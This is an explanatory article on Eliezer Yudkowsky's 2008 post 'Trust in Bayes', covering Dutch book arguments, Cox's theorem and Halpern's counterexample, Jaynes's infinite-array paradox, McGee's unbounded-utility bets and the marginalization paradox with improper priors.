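# "Trust in Bayes": Yudkowsky's case for trusting probability theory when it seems to yield a paradox

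## Bayesian probability and the theorems offered in its support

"Trust in Bayes" is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2008. Yudkowsky argues that a seeming paradox in probability theory almost always hides an illegal step, usually assuming an infinity instead of constructing it as the limit of finite cases. The title refers to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman after whom both a rule for revising beliefs and a school of thought about probability are named. For Bayesians, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and the rules of probability set the standard for such beliefs. Several theorems support that view, each with its own assumptions.

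### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Bayes's rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

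Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, recalls applying Bayes's rule to an old puzzle. A mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one of them is a boy. How probable is it that both are boys? The priors are 1/4 for two boys, 1/2 for one of each and 1/4 for two girls. A mother of two boys who makes such a remark has to mention a boy, so the likelihood is 1. A mother of one of each could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so the likelihood is 1/2, and for two girls it is 0. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so the posterior for two boys is 1/2. If she had instead answered yes when asked whether at least one was a boy, the likelihood for one of each would be 1, the products would be 1/4, 1/2 and 0, and the posterior for two boys would be 1/3.

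Someone in that conversation told Yudkowsky that 1/3 was the "orthodox" answer to both versions, because nobody can know how likely the mathematician was to say one thing or the other. The orthodoxy in question was frequentism. A frequentist treats probability as long-run frequency and judges a method by how often it errs over repeated use. On this view a single hypothesis, such as a claim about one particular drug, is true or false and has no probability of its own; what has a probability is the behaviour of a test over many samples. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, give the p-value as an example: it is the probability, under repeated sampling, of data at least as extreme as those observed. A Bayesian needs a prior and gets a probability for the hypothesis. A frequentist does without the prior, and does without that probability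 too. (The 1/3 was a poor advertisement for the school, incidentally. If mothers of one boy and one girl mention the girl half the time, the long-run frequency in the first version is also 1/2.)

### The Dutch book argument

None of this shows that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument that they should uses betting and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) follows de Finetti in defining probability as the price at which a gambler is willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

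A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money whatever happens, even though each bet is acceptable by that person's own credences. For a person with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells the person both tickets for $1.20, exactly one of them pays $1, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the person for 80 cents and collect $1, and the person would again lose 20 cents.

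The same trick works against other faults. Suppose a person has credence 0.3 that one horse will win a race, 0.2 that a second will, and 0.4 that one of the two will. The bookmaker sells the person the two separate tickets for a total of 50 cents and buys the joint ticket from them for 40. If either horse wins, each pays the other a dollar, and if neither wins, neither pays anything. The person loses 10 cents in every case.

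The rules of probability require that no credence is negative, that a logical certainty has credence 1, and that if A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. By the Dutch book theorem, if betting prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Dutch book argument needs the converse too because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, a sure loss is a reason to obey the rules only if obeying them makes it possible to avoid the loss. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets, a restriction that matters in infinite cases.

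Deriving a rule about belief from the theorem requires a further assumption, that a person will take either side of any bet at the price that matches their credence. People do not behave like that, and someone whose credences break the rules of probability can refuse to bet. The bookmaker also need not choose the side that harms them. If the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 *sells* both tickets, they are certain to gain 20 cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Hájek's remedy is to assume that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair. Sure gains are then no longer an advantage of breaking the rules, because people whose credences obey them can make sure gains too, while sure losses still happen only to people whose credences break them.

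The LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* discusses a common reply to the point about refusing, which is that every decision is a forced bet. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home, for example, is betting on a dry day. But even when bets are forced, the prices that avoid a sure loss can differ from the beliefs that are sensible to hold. Someone who must quote odds on an unproved mathematical statement is open to a sure loss at any price strictly between 0 and 1, because the statement is either logically true or logically false. Yet a credence of 0.5 may be sensible for someone who has no proof either way.

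It seems better to read the Dutch book as a sign of inconsistency, as Ramsey and de Finetti did, than as a forecast of financial ruin. The person at the races values the same payoff at 50 cents under one description and 40 cents under another, which is a fault even if no bookmaker exploits it. The argument still treats credences as prices, so anyone who doubts that beliefs work like prices has a reason to resist it. *Redesigning quantum theory* draws only a modest conclusion from the result, that the laws of probability are "essentially good advice" for people with a stake in success.

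The Dutch book theorem belongs to a family of coherence theorems, results on which beliefs or choices that break the rules of probability or expected utility incur some specified fault. (The complete class theorem, which came out of statistics, is another.)

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to reach the rules of probability without bets and without frequencies, from what any sensible measure of plausibility would have to look like. Cox's main conditions were these:

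1. The plausibility of a statement, given some background information, is a real number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is given.

With some added smoothness requirements, any such measure can be rescaled into probability. Rescaling is needed because people may use different units. Someone who thinks in odds, and calls rain "3 to 2 on" where others say 0.6, meets all the conditions and differs from a user of probabilities only in notation.

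The key step in the proof uses the third condition. Write *F* for the function that combines the plausibilities of the two parts. In probability theory *F* is multiplication, but Cox does not assume that. The plausibility of "A and B and C" should be the same whether one combines A and B first and then adds C, or combines B and C first and then adds A. So *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) must equal *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*), which means that *F* is associative. Cox showed that any smooth associative function of this kind becomes multiplication once the plausibilities are suitably rescaled. After the same rescaling, the second condition leads to the rule that the probabilities of A and "not A" sum to 1.

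People still rely on the result. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents it to engineers as proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, and *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) uses it to argue that courtroom judgments of which story is more plausible can be expressed in terms of probability. Other writers have attacked its conditions. The first, for instance, implies that any two statements can be compared, so a person must find a war next year more plausible, less plausible or exactly as plausible as a proof of some conjecture in geometry.

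### Halpern's counterexample and the repairs

The proof also has a gap. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; conference version 1996), Joseph Halpern constructed a system of beliefs about just 12 possibilities that meets Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, sorts the possibilities into four groups of three and gives each possibility a weight. To begin with, belief is simply share of weight, which is an ordinary probability. Halpern then shifts a tiny amount, δ, from the first member of the last group to the second, but only for beliefs whose background information leaves all three members of that group open. The resulting beliefs are:

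| Weights in the group | First member, given the first two | First two, given the group | First member, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, *F* has to combine the second and third columns into the fourth. There are two ways to group 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 when combining them. Combining the first two gives 3/11, by the top row, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19, by the third row. Combining the last two first gives 5/19, by the second row, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19, by the bottom row. The results differ, so *F* is not associative. If the beliefs were rescaled probabilities, *F* would be rescaled multiplication, and both groupings would have to give the same result.

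Cox's conditions don't rule out the mismatch because no single chain of reasoning about these 12 possibilities combines those three numbers. The argument about "A and B and C" establishes associativity only for triples of values that occur in some chain, and a finite domain supplies only finitely many of them. Requiring smoothness would not rule out the mismatch either, since Halpern's *F* is infinitely differentiable and the belief in "not A" is exactly 1 minus the belief in A. However, the beliefs in his example lie within δ of a genuine probability, and Halpern conjectures that everything that satisfies Cox's conditions is close, in some sense, to probability.

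In 1994, the logician Jeff Paris had already found an assumption that repairs the theorem. Under his density requirement, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the domain must contain a chain of statements whose successive plausibilities come as close as one likes to those numbers. The theorem holds under this assumption, but no finite domain can satisfy it. As Terenin and Draper point out, the repaired theorem therefore does not cover the roll of two ordinary dice.

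Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, considers the alternatives and finds none of them natural. One can enlarge a finite domain with infinitely many imaginary coin tosses, but then a person needs well-behaved beliefs about events no one cares about. One can also assume outright that *F* is associative everywhere, as Cox did in 1946, which Halpern acknowledges after first overlooking it. But that assumption already supplies much of the theorem's result, and the proof also needs a second, stranger equation to hold for the function that governs "not A". All the versions Halpern knew of rule out beliefs that come in only a fixed number of grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". Halpern did not conclude that anyone should give up probability, which has other justifications.

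Later authors have found less demanding repairs. Terenin and Draper replace density with the axiom that if a system of plausibilities works for one event, it must also work for the same event happening twice. Their version covers dice. Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts afresh, without assuming that plausibilities are numbers. It requires only that four features of ordinary logic be preserved: equivalent statements are equally plausible; introducing a new symbol as shorthand changes nothing; irrelevant information changes nothing; and if, given the premise, A implies B but B does not imply A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

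These four requirements determine the probabilities in finite cases. If we know only that "A or B" is true, three combinations of truth and falsehood are possible. A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. The drawback is that all combinations the premise allows count equally. Someone who thinks a coin is biased therefore has to add the reasons to the premise as further statements, and Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge can take that form.

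### Jaynes and probability as extended logic

Yudkowsky encountered Cox's theorem in the work of Edwin T. Jaynes, a theoretical physicist at Washington University in St. Louis who died in 1998. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004) describes Jaynes as the champion of the principle of maximum entropy, the advice to choose the most uncertain probability distribution that fits what one knows. The theme of Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which circulated in draft for years before it came out in 2003, is "probability theory as extended logic". Ordinary logic deals with what follows for certain. Jaynes imagined a robot that also has to reason sensibly about statements it cannot settle, and used Cox's theorem to argue that the robot must follow the rules of probability.

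Halpern's counterexample is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted that every problem begin with finite sets and allowed infinite ones only as the outcome of a well-behaved limit. Terenin and Draper note that a lemma in Jaynes's proof can hold only if a certain set is infinite. Halpern suggests a solution that fits Jaynes's outlook. If a single notion of belief applies across all finite domains, and *F* is the same in each, then the domains together can supply the density that none of them has alone.

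Readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, noticed the problem early. *Book Club Update, Chapter 2 of Probability Theory*, from a 2010 reading group on Jaynes, points to a discussion of a hidden assumption in the theorem. When a reader later asked what Halpern's result meant for the site, the replies mostly treated the gap as a technicality that reasonable extra assumptions would fill. One regular doubted that many people there had become Bayesians because of Cox's theorem.

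Jaynes appealed to Yudkowsky for more than one theorem. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky describes thinking of probability theory as a handy tool until Jaynes's book presented it as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". On this view, a person who lacked computing power might have to approximate the rules, but would get worse results. Jaynes would solve a problem in several legitimate ways to show that the answer came out the same, and where other people had reached a different answer, would find the step at which they went wrong. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky recalls how forcefully Jaynes disposed of "paradoxes" that critics had brought against Bayesianism. "Trust in Bayes" adopts both Jaynes's confidence and Jaynes's method.

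## Yudkowsky's argument in January 2008

Yudkowsky led up to "Trust in Bayes" with two other posts from the same month. *Beautiful Probability* explains why he expected probability theory to be free of contradictions, and *Trust in Math* deals with a proof that 2 = 1.

### Bayes as a law

In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasts two attitudes to statistics. Some statisticians keep a box of tools and pick whichever suits the problem, so they do not mind if two tools give different answers from the same data. Yudkowsky thinks of probability theory as a law. There are many ways to work out 10 + 10, and if one of them gives 19, it contains a mistake. He expects the same of probabilities because of Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument. From these he infers that any non-Bayesian method must break one of Cox's conditions and expose its user to sure losses.

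The exact Bayesian calculation is often too long for any computer. Yudkowsky answers this objection with the Carnot engine, an idealised engine; no real engine running between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the second law of thermodynamics, which sets the limit, still applies to car engines, and engineers who know it can get closer to the ideal. He argues that approximate statistical methods likewise work to the extent that they approximate the Bayesian calculation. For example, ordinary linear regression gives the same line as a Bayesian calculation that assumes bell-shaped errors and starts with a uniform prior over the possible lines.

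The comparison makes Bayes look slightly more secure than it is. Physicists trust the second law of thermodynamics partly because no engine has ever broken it, whereas Yudkowsky's case for Bayes is based on theorems, and Halpern found a gap in one of them.

### A proof that 2 = 1

In *Trust in Math*, published on 15 January, Yudkowsky recalls a character in a Robert Heinlein novel who claims to have seen a perfectly logical proof that 2 = 1. The usual version begins by setting *x* and *y* both equal to 1:

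1. *x* = *y*
2. *x*² = *xy*
3. *x*² − *y*² = *xy* − *y*²
4. (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) = *y*(*x* − *y*)
5. *x* + *y* = *y*
6. 2 = 1

Substituting 1 for *x* and *y* in every line shows where the mistake is. Line 4 becomes 0 = 0, which is true, but line 5 becomes 2 = 1, which is false. The step between them divides both sides by *x* − *y*, which is zero.

Yudkowsky is more interested in what to think before finding the mistake. An apparently valid proof that 2 = 1 is evidence against arithmetic. But mathematicians have proved millions of theorems in arithmetic without meeting a contradiction, which is a great deal of evidence for it. He concludes that one should expect the proof to contain a flaw and look for it, because continuing to believe in arithmetic without looking would be blind faith.

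Some invented numbers show how this works as an update. Suppose the prior odds that arithmetic is inconsistent are 1 to a million, and that if it is inconsistent, a proof like this one is certain to turn up. If arithmetic is consistent, suppose there is still a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a bad proof that looks good. The proof then multiplies the odds by 100, to 1 to 10,000. Now suppose that a careful search would expose 99 in 100 bad proofs. If one search finds nothing, the odds become 1 to 100. If a second finds nothing, they are even, and after a third they are 100 to 1 in favour of a real contradiction. So a good track record is a reason to keep looking for a while, but it does not protect arithmetic for ever. (The searches have to be independent, which they are not if everyone overlooks the same step.)

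Yudkowsky admits that this way of thinking is dangerous, because it means checking unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Two people who see the same arguments in a different order can end up with different beliefs, because each looked for flaws only in the arguments that came second. He suggests asking what other bad proofs one has already accepted, and perhaps being stricter with the next argument one likes.

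### What the track record supports

*Trust in Bayes* followed on 29 January and applies the same reasoning to probability. Critics have announced many paradoxes in Bayesian mathematics that turned out to contain errors, so someone who meets a new one should expect another error. The usual error is to assume an infinity, which Yudkowsky compares to the disguised division by zero in false algebraic proofs. He also warns against using different background knowledge in different parts of a calculation, and against using an improper prior (one whose total is infinite) without treating it as the limit of proper priors.

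Yudkowsky ends the post by claiming that the mathematics provably follows from its axioms. He does not name Cox in it, and his argument that those axioms should govern belief is in an earlier post, *Beautiful Probability*.

They do need to go back, because the track record is good evidence only that the theory is consistent. Finite cases hardly need that evidence, since finite probabilities are shares of a total, and a contradiction in them would be a contradiction in the arithmetic of fractions. But a consistent theory may still be the wrong guide to belief. Euclid's geometry is as consistent as ordinary arithmetic, but so are geometries that contradict it, and physicists had to look at the world to find out which one describes space. Frequentists also use the standard rules of probability when they calculate a p-value, so the failure of every attempt to derive a contradiction counts in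 their favour too. When LessWrong readers reread the post in January 2012, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Trust in Bayes* complained about people who claim that mathematics proves something about the real world but never show that their mathematics models it. To answer that complaint, Yudkowsky would need either the theorems or a record of good predictions.

### Jaynes's array

The first of the post's two main examples comes from *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a chapter of Jaynes's then unpublished book. It relies on the elementary rule that the probability of an event is a weighted average of its probabilities in the separate cases, and so must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. If a coin toss decides whether someone rolls a four-sided or a ten-sided die, the chance of a 1 is somewhere between 1/10 and 1/4.

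Suppose an array is *M* cells wide and *N* cells tall, and every cell is equally likely. Let *i* number the columns from the left and *j* number the rows from the bottom, and let X be the event that *i* < *j*. If the array is 5 wide and 7 tall, X is true in 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 cells of the successive columns, or 20 cells out of 35, so P(X) = 4/7. The probability of X within a column falls from 6/7 in the first to 2/7 in the last, and within a row it rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. P(X) lies in both ranges, as the rule requires.

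Now suppose the array is infinite in both directions. Each row has finitely many cells where *i* < *j* and infinitely many where *i* ≥ *j*, so the probability of X seems to be 0 in every row. In each column the reverse is true, so the probability of X seems to be 1 in every column. P(X) would then have to be both 0 and 1. Writers on the foundations of probability call it nonconglomerability when an event's probability lies outside the range of its conditional probabilities across a set of exclusive and exhaustive cases. Jaynes complained that nonconglomerability had become "a minor industry" and thought it arose from taking limits carelessly.

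A large finite array shows what goes wrong. In a square array with sides of 1,000, the probability of X is 9/1,000 in row 10 and 899/1,000 in row 900. As the square grows, the probability in both rows shrinks towards 0, but new rows keep appearing above them, and the average over the whole array stays close to 1/2. The infinite array has only rows at a fixed height and none near the top, where X is likely. Jaynes points out that relabelling can even reverse the answer. If the columns of a growing square are numbered from the right, the probability of X in each numbered column tends to 0 instead of 1.

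The limit of P(X) depends on the shape of the array. Yudkowsky writes in the post that it approaches *M*/*N*, which is a slip: for an array twice as wide as it is tall, that would be a probability of 2. Jaynes's exact count gives these limits:

- 1 − *M*/(2*N*) when *M* ≤ *N*
- *N*/(2*M*) when *M* ≥ *N*

So P(X) tends to 1/2 for a square, 3/4 for an array twice as tall as it is wide, and 1/4 for one twice as wide as it is tall. The slip does not affect the argument. An array described only as "infinite" has no particular ratio of width to height, and P(X) can tend to any value from 0 to 1, depending on how the sides grow.

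Jaynes's remedy was to start with finite sets and take the limit last, a policy he extended to improper priors. He also described how to produce paradoxes by starting with a well-behaved problem, going to infinity without specifying how, and then asking a question whose answer depends on how the limit is taken. But he only conjectured that all correct results in probability are theorems about finite sets or well-behaved limits of them, and he conceded that his judgment might be too harsh.

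A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* offered a narrower diagnosis, that nobody can pick a random integer with all integers equally likely. The same is true of the cells, because if each has probability zero, the total is zero, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. (This assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up even when there are infinitely many of them.) On this diagnosis, the paradox comes from the equal weights rather than the infinite array. If cell (*i*, *j*) instead has probability 1/2^(*i*+*j*), the total is 1, P(X) is 1/3, and there is no paradox. Jaynes could reply that an infinite sum is itself a limit of finite sums, which would make the two diagnoses similar.

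### McGee's bets

Yudkowsky's other main example is about decisions. A person's utility scale is unbounded if for every outcome some other outcome is better by any chosen amount. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against anyone with such a scale. In Yudkowsky's version, a dollar stands for one unit of utility, and McGee tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss he offers an endless list of bets:

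| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 4 | $45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

Every bet looks worth taking, and the expected gains add up to 1/2. But someone who takes them all loses $1 no matter when tails first appears. If it first appears on toss 3, for instance, they win $9 on the second bet and lose $10 on the third.

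The discrepancy comes from the prize on the last bet. Someone who takes only the first three bets loses $1 with probability 7/8 but has a 1/16 chance of winning $21, which is worth about $1.31 in expectation. As they take more bets, the final prize grows and becomes less likely, and its contribution to the expected gain rises towards $1.50. With infinitely many bets, there is no last bet and so no final prize. The expected gain from the first *n* bets therefore tends to +$0.50 as *n* grows, while the expected gain from all of them is −$1.

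Yudkowsky calls himself an "infinite set atheist" and thinks Jaynes would never have allowed an infinite list of bets. But he can imagine a universe in which McGee's resources grow without limit, so he accepts the game and questions the inference. He asks why the right decision about the whole list should be the limit of the right decisions about the first *n* bets, if the payoff from taking every bet is not the limit of the payoffs from taking the first *n*.

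Yudkowsky prefers a version with stakes of −1/+6, −6/+20 and −20/+56, in which each bet adds an expected dollar. (Together, those bets lose $1 half the time and otherwise break even, so they are not quite a Dutch book. Stakes of −1/+6, −7/+22 and −23/+62 would restore the sure loss.) The problem then looks like an offer to pay any whole number of dollars one names. There is no best number, because the next is always better, but it would be strange to infer that a rational person's desires must have a limit.

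He adds that a ceiling on utility would not remove the difficulty. Suppose someone's utility can never exceed $1. They are offered 50 cents today, then 75 cents tomorrow if they give up the 50, then 87.5 cents the day after if they give up the 75, and so on forever. Each swap is an improvement, but someone who accepts them all never gets anything.

### Satan's Apple

For a fuller argument, Yudkowsky refers to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). In its example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She can take finitely many without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she has to leave the Garden, which she wants to avoid above all. Satan argues that she should take piece 1 because, whatever she does about the other pieces, it gives her more apple and cannot change whether she has to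 leave. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

With finitely many options, reasoning like Satan's is sound. There is a best plan, and it must include the better choice at each point, because otherwise swapping that choice in would improve it. Eve has no best plan, because one more piece would improve any finite helping, and she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many. So even though taking a given piece is always better, she is not obliged to choose a plan that includes it. She does well to take some large finite number of pieces, and someone facing McGee's list does well to take some large finite number of bets.

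This works if Eve decides about all the pieces at once. But Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so lose the Garden, if she decides about them one at a time, cannot bind herself to a plan, and is sure that no choice will influence later ones. Someone who plans to take a million of McGee's bets and then stop has the same problem. The next bet still has a positive expected gain, and an intention to stop is no reason to decline it. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this version in the post, and his reply to McGee works only if the bettor decides about the whole list at once or can commit to a plan.

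### Krishnaswami's objection

Neel Krishnaswami, the commenter who had sent Yudkowsky McGee's paper, told him he had profoundly misunderstood it. Krishnaswami argued that judging bets one at a time by their expected value makes sense only if the expected value of the whole series equals the sum of the bets' expected values. This equality is guaranteed if utility is bounded, but can fail otherwise. In his view, Yudkowsky had become a Bayesian decision theorist who did not choose by expected utility and thought it rational to accept a Dutch book.

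Yudkowsky replied that bounding utility to fix the calculation would mean adopting the wrong morality, because a person with bounded utility would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of unimaginably more. He also objected to McGee's arithmetic, in which the expected gains of the odd-numbered bets add up to 1/3 and those of the even-numbered bets to 1/6, yet the two sets together are supposed to be worth −$1.

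Krishnaswami answered that reordering the terms of some infinite series changes their sum, so this series cannot legitimately be split in two. He was right that the split fails, and the problem with the odd-numbered bets is even worse than he suggested. Listed toss by toss, their contributions are −1/2, +3/4, −5/4, +21/16 and so on, with alternating signs and sizes approaching 3/2. Pairing each loss with the gain from the same bet gives a total of 1/3. Leaving the first loss unpaired and pairing each gain with the next loss gives −7/6. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from a similar series that this set of bets has no expected value. Yudkowsky said that he had never assumed the split was legitimate and that his complaint was that it was not.

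Krishnaswami pointed out that a bound stops the endless swaps if the person also discounts the future. Someone who values tomorrow's money at 90% of today's would give up 50 cents for 75 and then 75 for 87.5. They would refuse the next swap, since 93.75 cents tomorrow is worth about 84 cents to them today.

Yudkowsky kept asking why a Bayesian had to take all of McGee's bets. The Bayesian could accept some enormous finite number of them, do very well, and fail to maximise expected utility only because there was no maximum. Krishnaswami never showed that this was impossible. But his main point also holds: "maximise expected utility" can't be followed when every option has a better one, so the sensible advice to take a lot of bets and stop needs some other basis.

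The exchange also shows that McGee's bets have little in common with the proof that 2 = 1, which contains a false line. McGee's sums are all correct, and the expected gain from taking every bet is −$1. The step from "each of these bets is worth taking" to "all of them together are worth taking" fails, because no rule of probability allows it for an infinite list.

### Relying on finite Dutch books

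Two weeks after appealing to Dutch books in *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky set out to explain one away. Krishnaswami had argued in an earlier comment that anyone who allows unbounded utility and infinitely many possible states of the world has to accept that a rational person may buy a Dutch book, which threatens the use of Dutch books to justify probability.

In a passage quoted in the later LessWrong post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee grants that nobody ever faces infinitely many bets, but finds it surprising that rationality should depend on having only finitely many choices. Arntzenius and colleagues give a better reason for treating finite and infinite cases differently than the absence of infinite bets in practice. Dutch book arguments rely on the assumption that anyone who judges each bet favourable is committed to judging the package favourable. This is true of a finite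 package if the person's credences obey the rules of probability, because expected gains add up. It can fail for an infinite package even if the person's credences obey those rules, and Satan's Apple shows a similar failure where no chance is involved. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, whatever their force in finite ones.

A person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can escape the bookmaker by changing them. But McGee's victim has a credence of 1/2 in heads on each toss of a fair coin, which is surely right, so the sure loss can't show that those credences are wrong.

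In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each equally likely. Satan offers a separate bet on every planet: Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet *n*, and otherwise receives $1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. Each bet looks excellent to Gabriel, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others. If infinite Dutch books don't count against a person's credences, this one doesn't count against Gabriel's, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that reasonable credences may be nonconglomerable, as his are. Jaynes thought nonconglomerability was simply a mistake. Yudkowsky relies on Jaynes for the array and on Arntzenius and colleagues for McGee's bets, but his post does not mention that they disagree about this.

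In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild proposes a compromise that sorts infinite Dutch books by how the bets add up. He draws on a theorem of the statistician David Freedman. If infinite lists of bets are allowed only when their running totals stay within some fixed limit, then a Dutch book is possible against exactly those credences that break the rules of probability, including countable additivity. The bets against Gabriel qualify because his running total stays between −$2 and +$1, but McGee's do not because their prizes grow without limit.

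That would let Yudkowsky keep Jaynes's verdict on equal weights and still reject McGee's argument. However, Lopez-Wild defends the restriction partly by arguing that no real bookmaker has unlimited funds, and Yudkowsky had already agreed to imagine one who does.

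## Whether infinite cases are always to blame

Yudkowsky advises anyone who meets a paradox to look for an assumed infinity, or for an improper prior that was not treated as the limit of proper ones. The marginalization paradox is a good test of that advice. The statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published it in 1972 and expanded it with James Zidek in 1973.

### The marginalization paradox

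*Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) sets out Stone and Dawid's example, which involves two random waiting times. These could be the lifetimes of two components that fail at random without ageing. The second fails at an unknown rate φ, and the first fails θ times as fast. Only θ is of interest, and it has a proper prior, but the prior for φ is uniform over all positive numbers and therefore improper.

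Two Bayesians, Ann and Bob, share these priors. Ann knows both lifetimes, while Bob knows only *z*, the second lifetime divided by the first. Ann averages over φ and finds that the posterior for each θ is proportional to its prior times θ/(θ + *z*)³. The distribution of *z* depends only on θ, so Bob finds that the posterior is proportional to the prior times θ/(θ + *z*)². Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal priors, and the components last equally long, so that *z* = 1. Ann's weights are 1/8 and 3/64, which give her a credence of 8/11 that θ is 1. Bob's weights are 1/4 and 3/16, which give him a credence of 4/7.

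Ann knows more than Bob, but that doesn't seem to explain why their answers differ. Her answer depends on the lifetimes only through *z*, so she could apparently forget everything except *z* and still say 8/11. She would then have the same information as Bob but a different answer.

Proper priors never lead to this conflict. Suppose φ is uniform between 0 and 1,000 failures a year. Bob still says 4/7, but Ann's answer now depends on the lifetimes themselves. It is close to 8/11 if both components last a year, and close to 1/4 if both fail within five minutes, because such short lifetimes are more likely if θ is 3. Her credence averages 4/7 over all the lifetimes she might see with *z* = 1.

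Jaynes argued with Dawid, Stone and Zidek about the paradox for years. He held that they had reasoned intuitively about infinite quantities, and that a careful analysis would show that Ann and Bob had different prior information. The paradox mattered to him because he wanted a single correct prior for every state of information, including ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should give equal weight to the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on without end. The total weight is then infinite, so a prior for ignorance is typically improper.

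Timothy Wallstrom of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who wrote several papers on the dispute, agrees with Jaynes about the source of the trouble in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, but finds the point about prior information unconvincing. He objects to the step in which Ann forgets the lifetimes. Under the improper prior, the lifetimes that share a given *z* have infinite total weight, so the step amounts to cancelling an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) requires, for the step to be valid, that both the distribution of the full data and that of *z* can be divided into countably many pieces of finite weight. The distribution of *z* fails this condition.

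So far Yudkowsky's diagnosis does very well. Cancelling an infinity is much like dividing by zero, and it hides just as easily.

### Two ways to take the limit

His remedy is less successful. Wallstrom (2007) points out in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that both sides agreed that an improper prior has meaning only as a limit of proper priors, but disagreed about which limit to take. Jaynes used pointwise limits, in which he held the data fixed and examined the posterior as the proper priors spread out. Stone preferred probability limits, which require the error in the limiting posterior to shrink to zero when averaged over the data expected under each proper prior.

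If both lifetimes stay fixed at a year while the cap on φ rises, Ann's credence tends to 8/11. This pointwise limit is accurate for those lifetimes, but they become less and less likely as the cap rises. With a cap of 1,000 failures a year, the second component has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a year.

Stone had a starker example. Someone measures an unknown quantity θ with a bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is 1, and uses a prior that grows like *e*<sup>θ</sup>. If the measurement is *x*, Bayes's rule gives a posterior centred on *x* + 1. This prior can be treated as the limit of bell-shaped priors with mean *n* and variance *n* as *n* grows. When *n* is 10,000, a measurement of 5 gives a posterior centred very close to 6, as the formula predicts. However, a person with that prior expects a measurement within a few hundred of 10,000, and a measurement of exactly 10,000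 gives a posterior centred on 10,000, not the 10,001 that the formula predicts. The probability limit of the posteriors is centred on *x*.

Wallstrom proved that probability limits avoid the marginalization paradox, but pointwise limits produce it because they give the same answers as applying Bayes's rule to the improper prior. So treating an improper prior as a limit of proper ones is not enough to avoid the paradox. Jaynes did this and still got the formula that causes the conflict.

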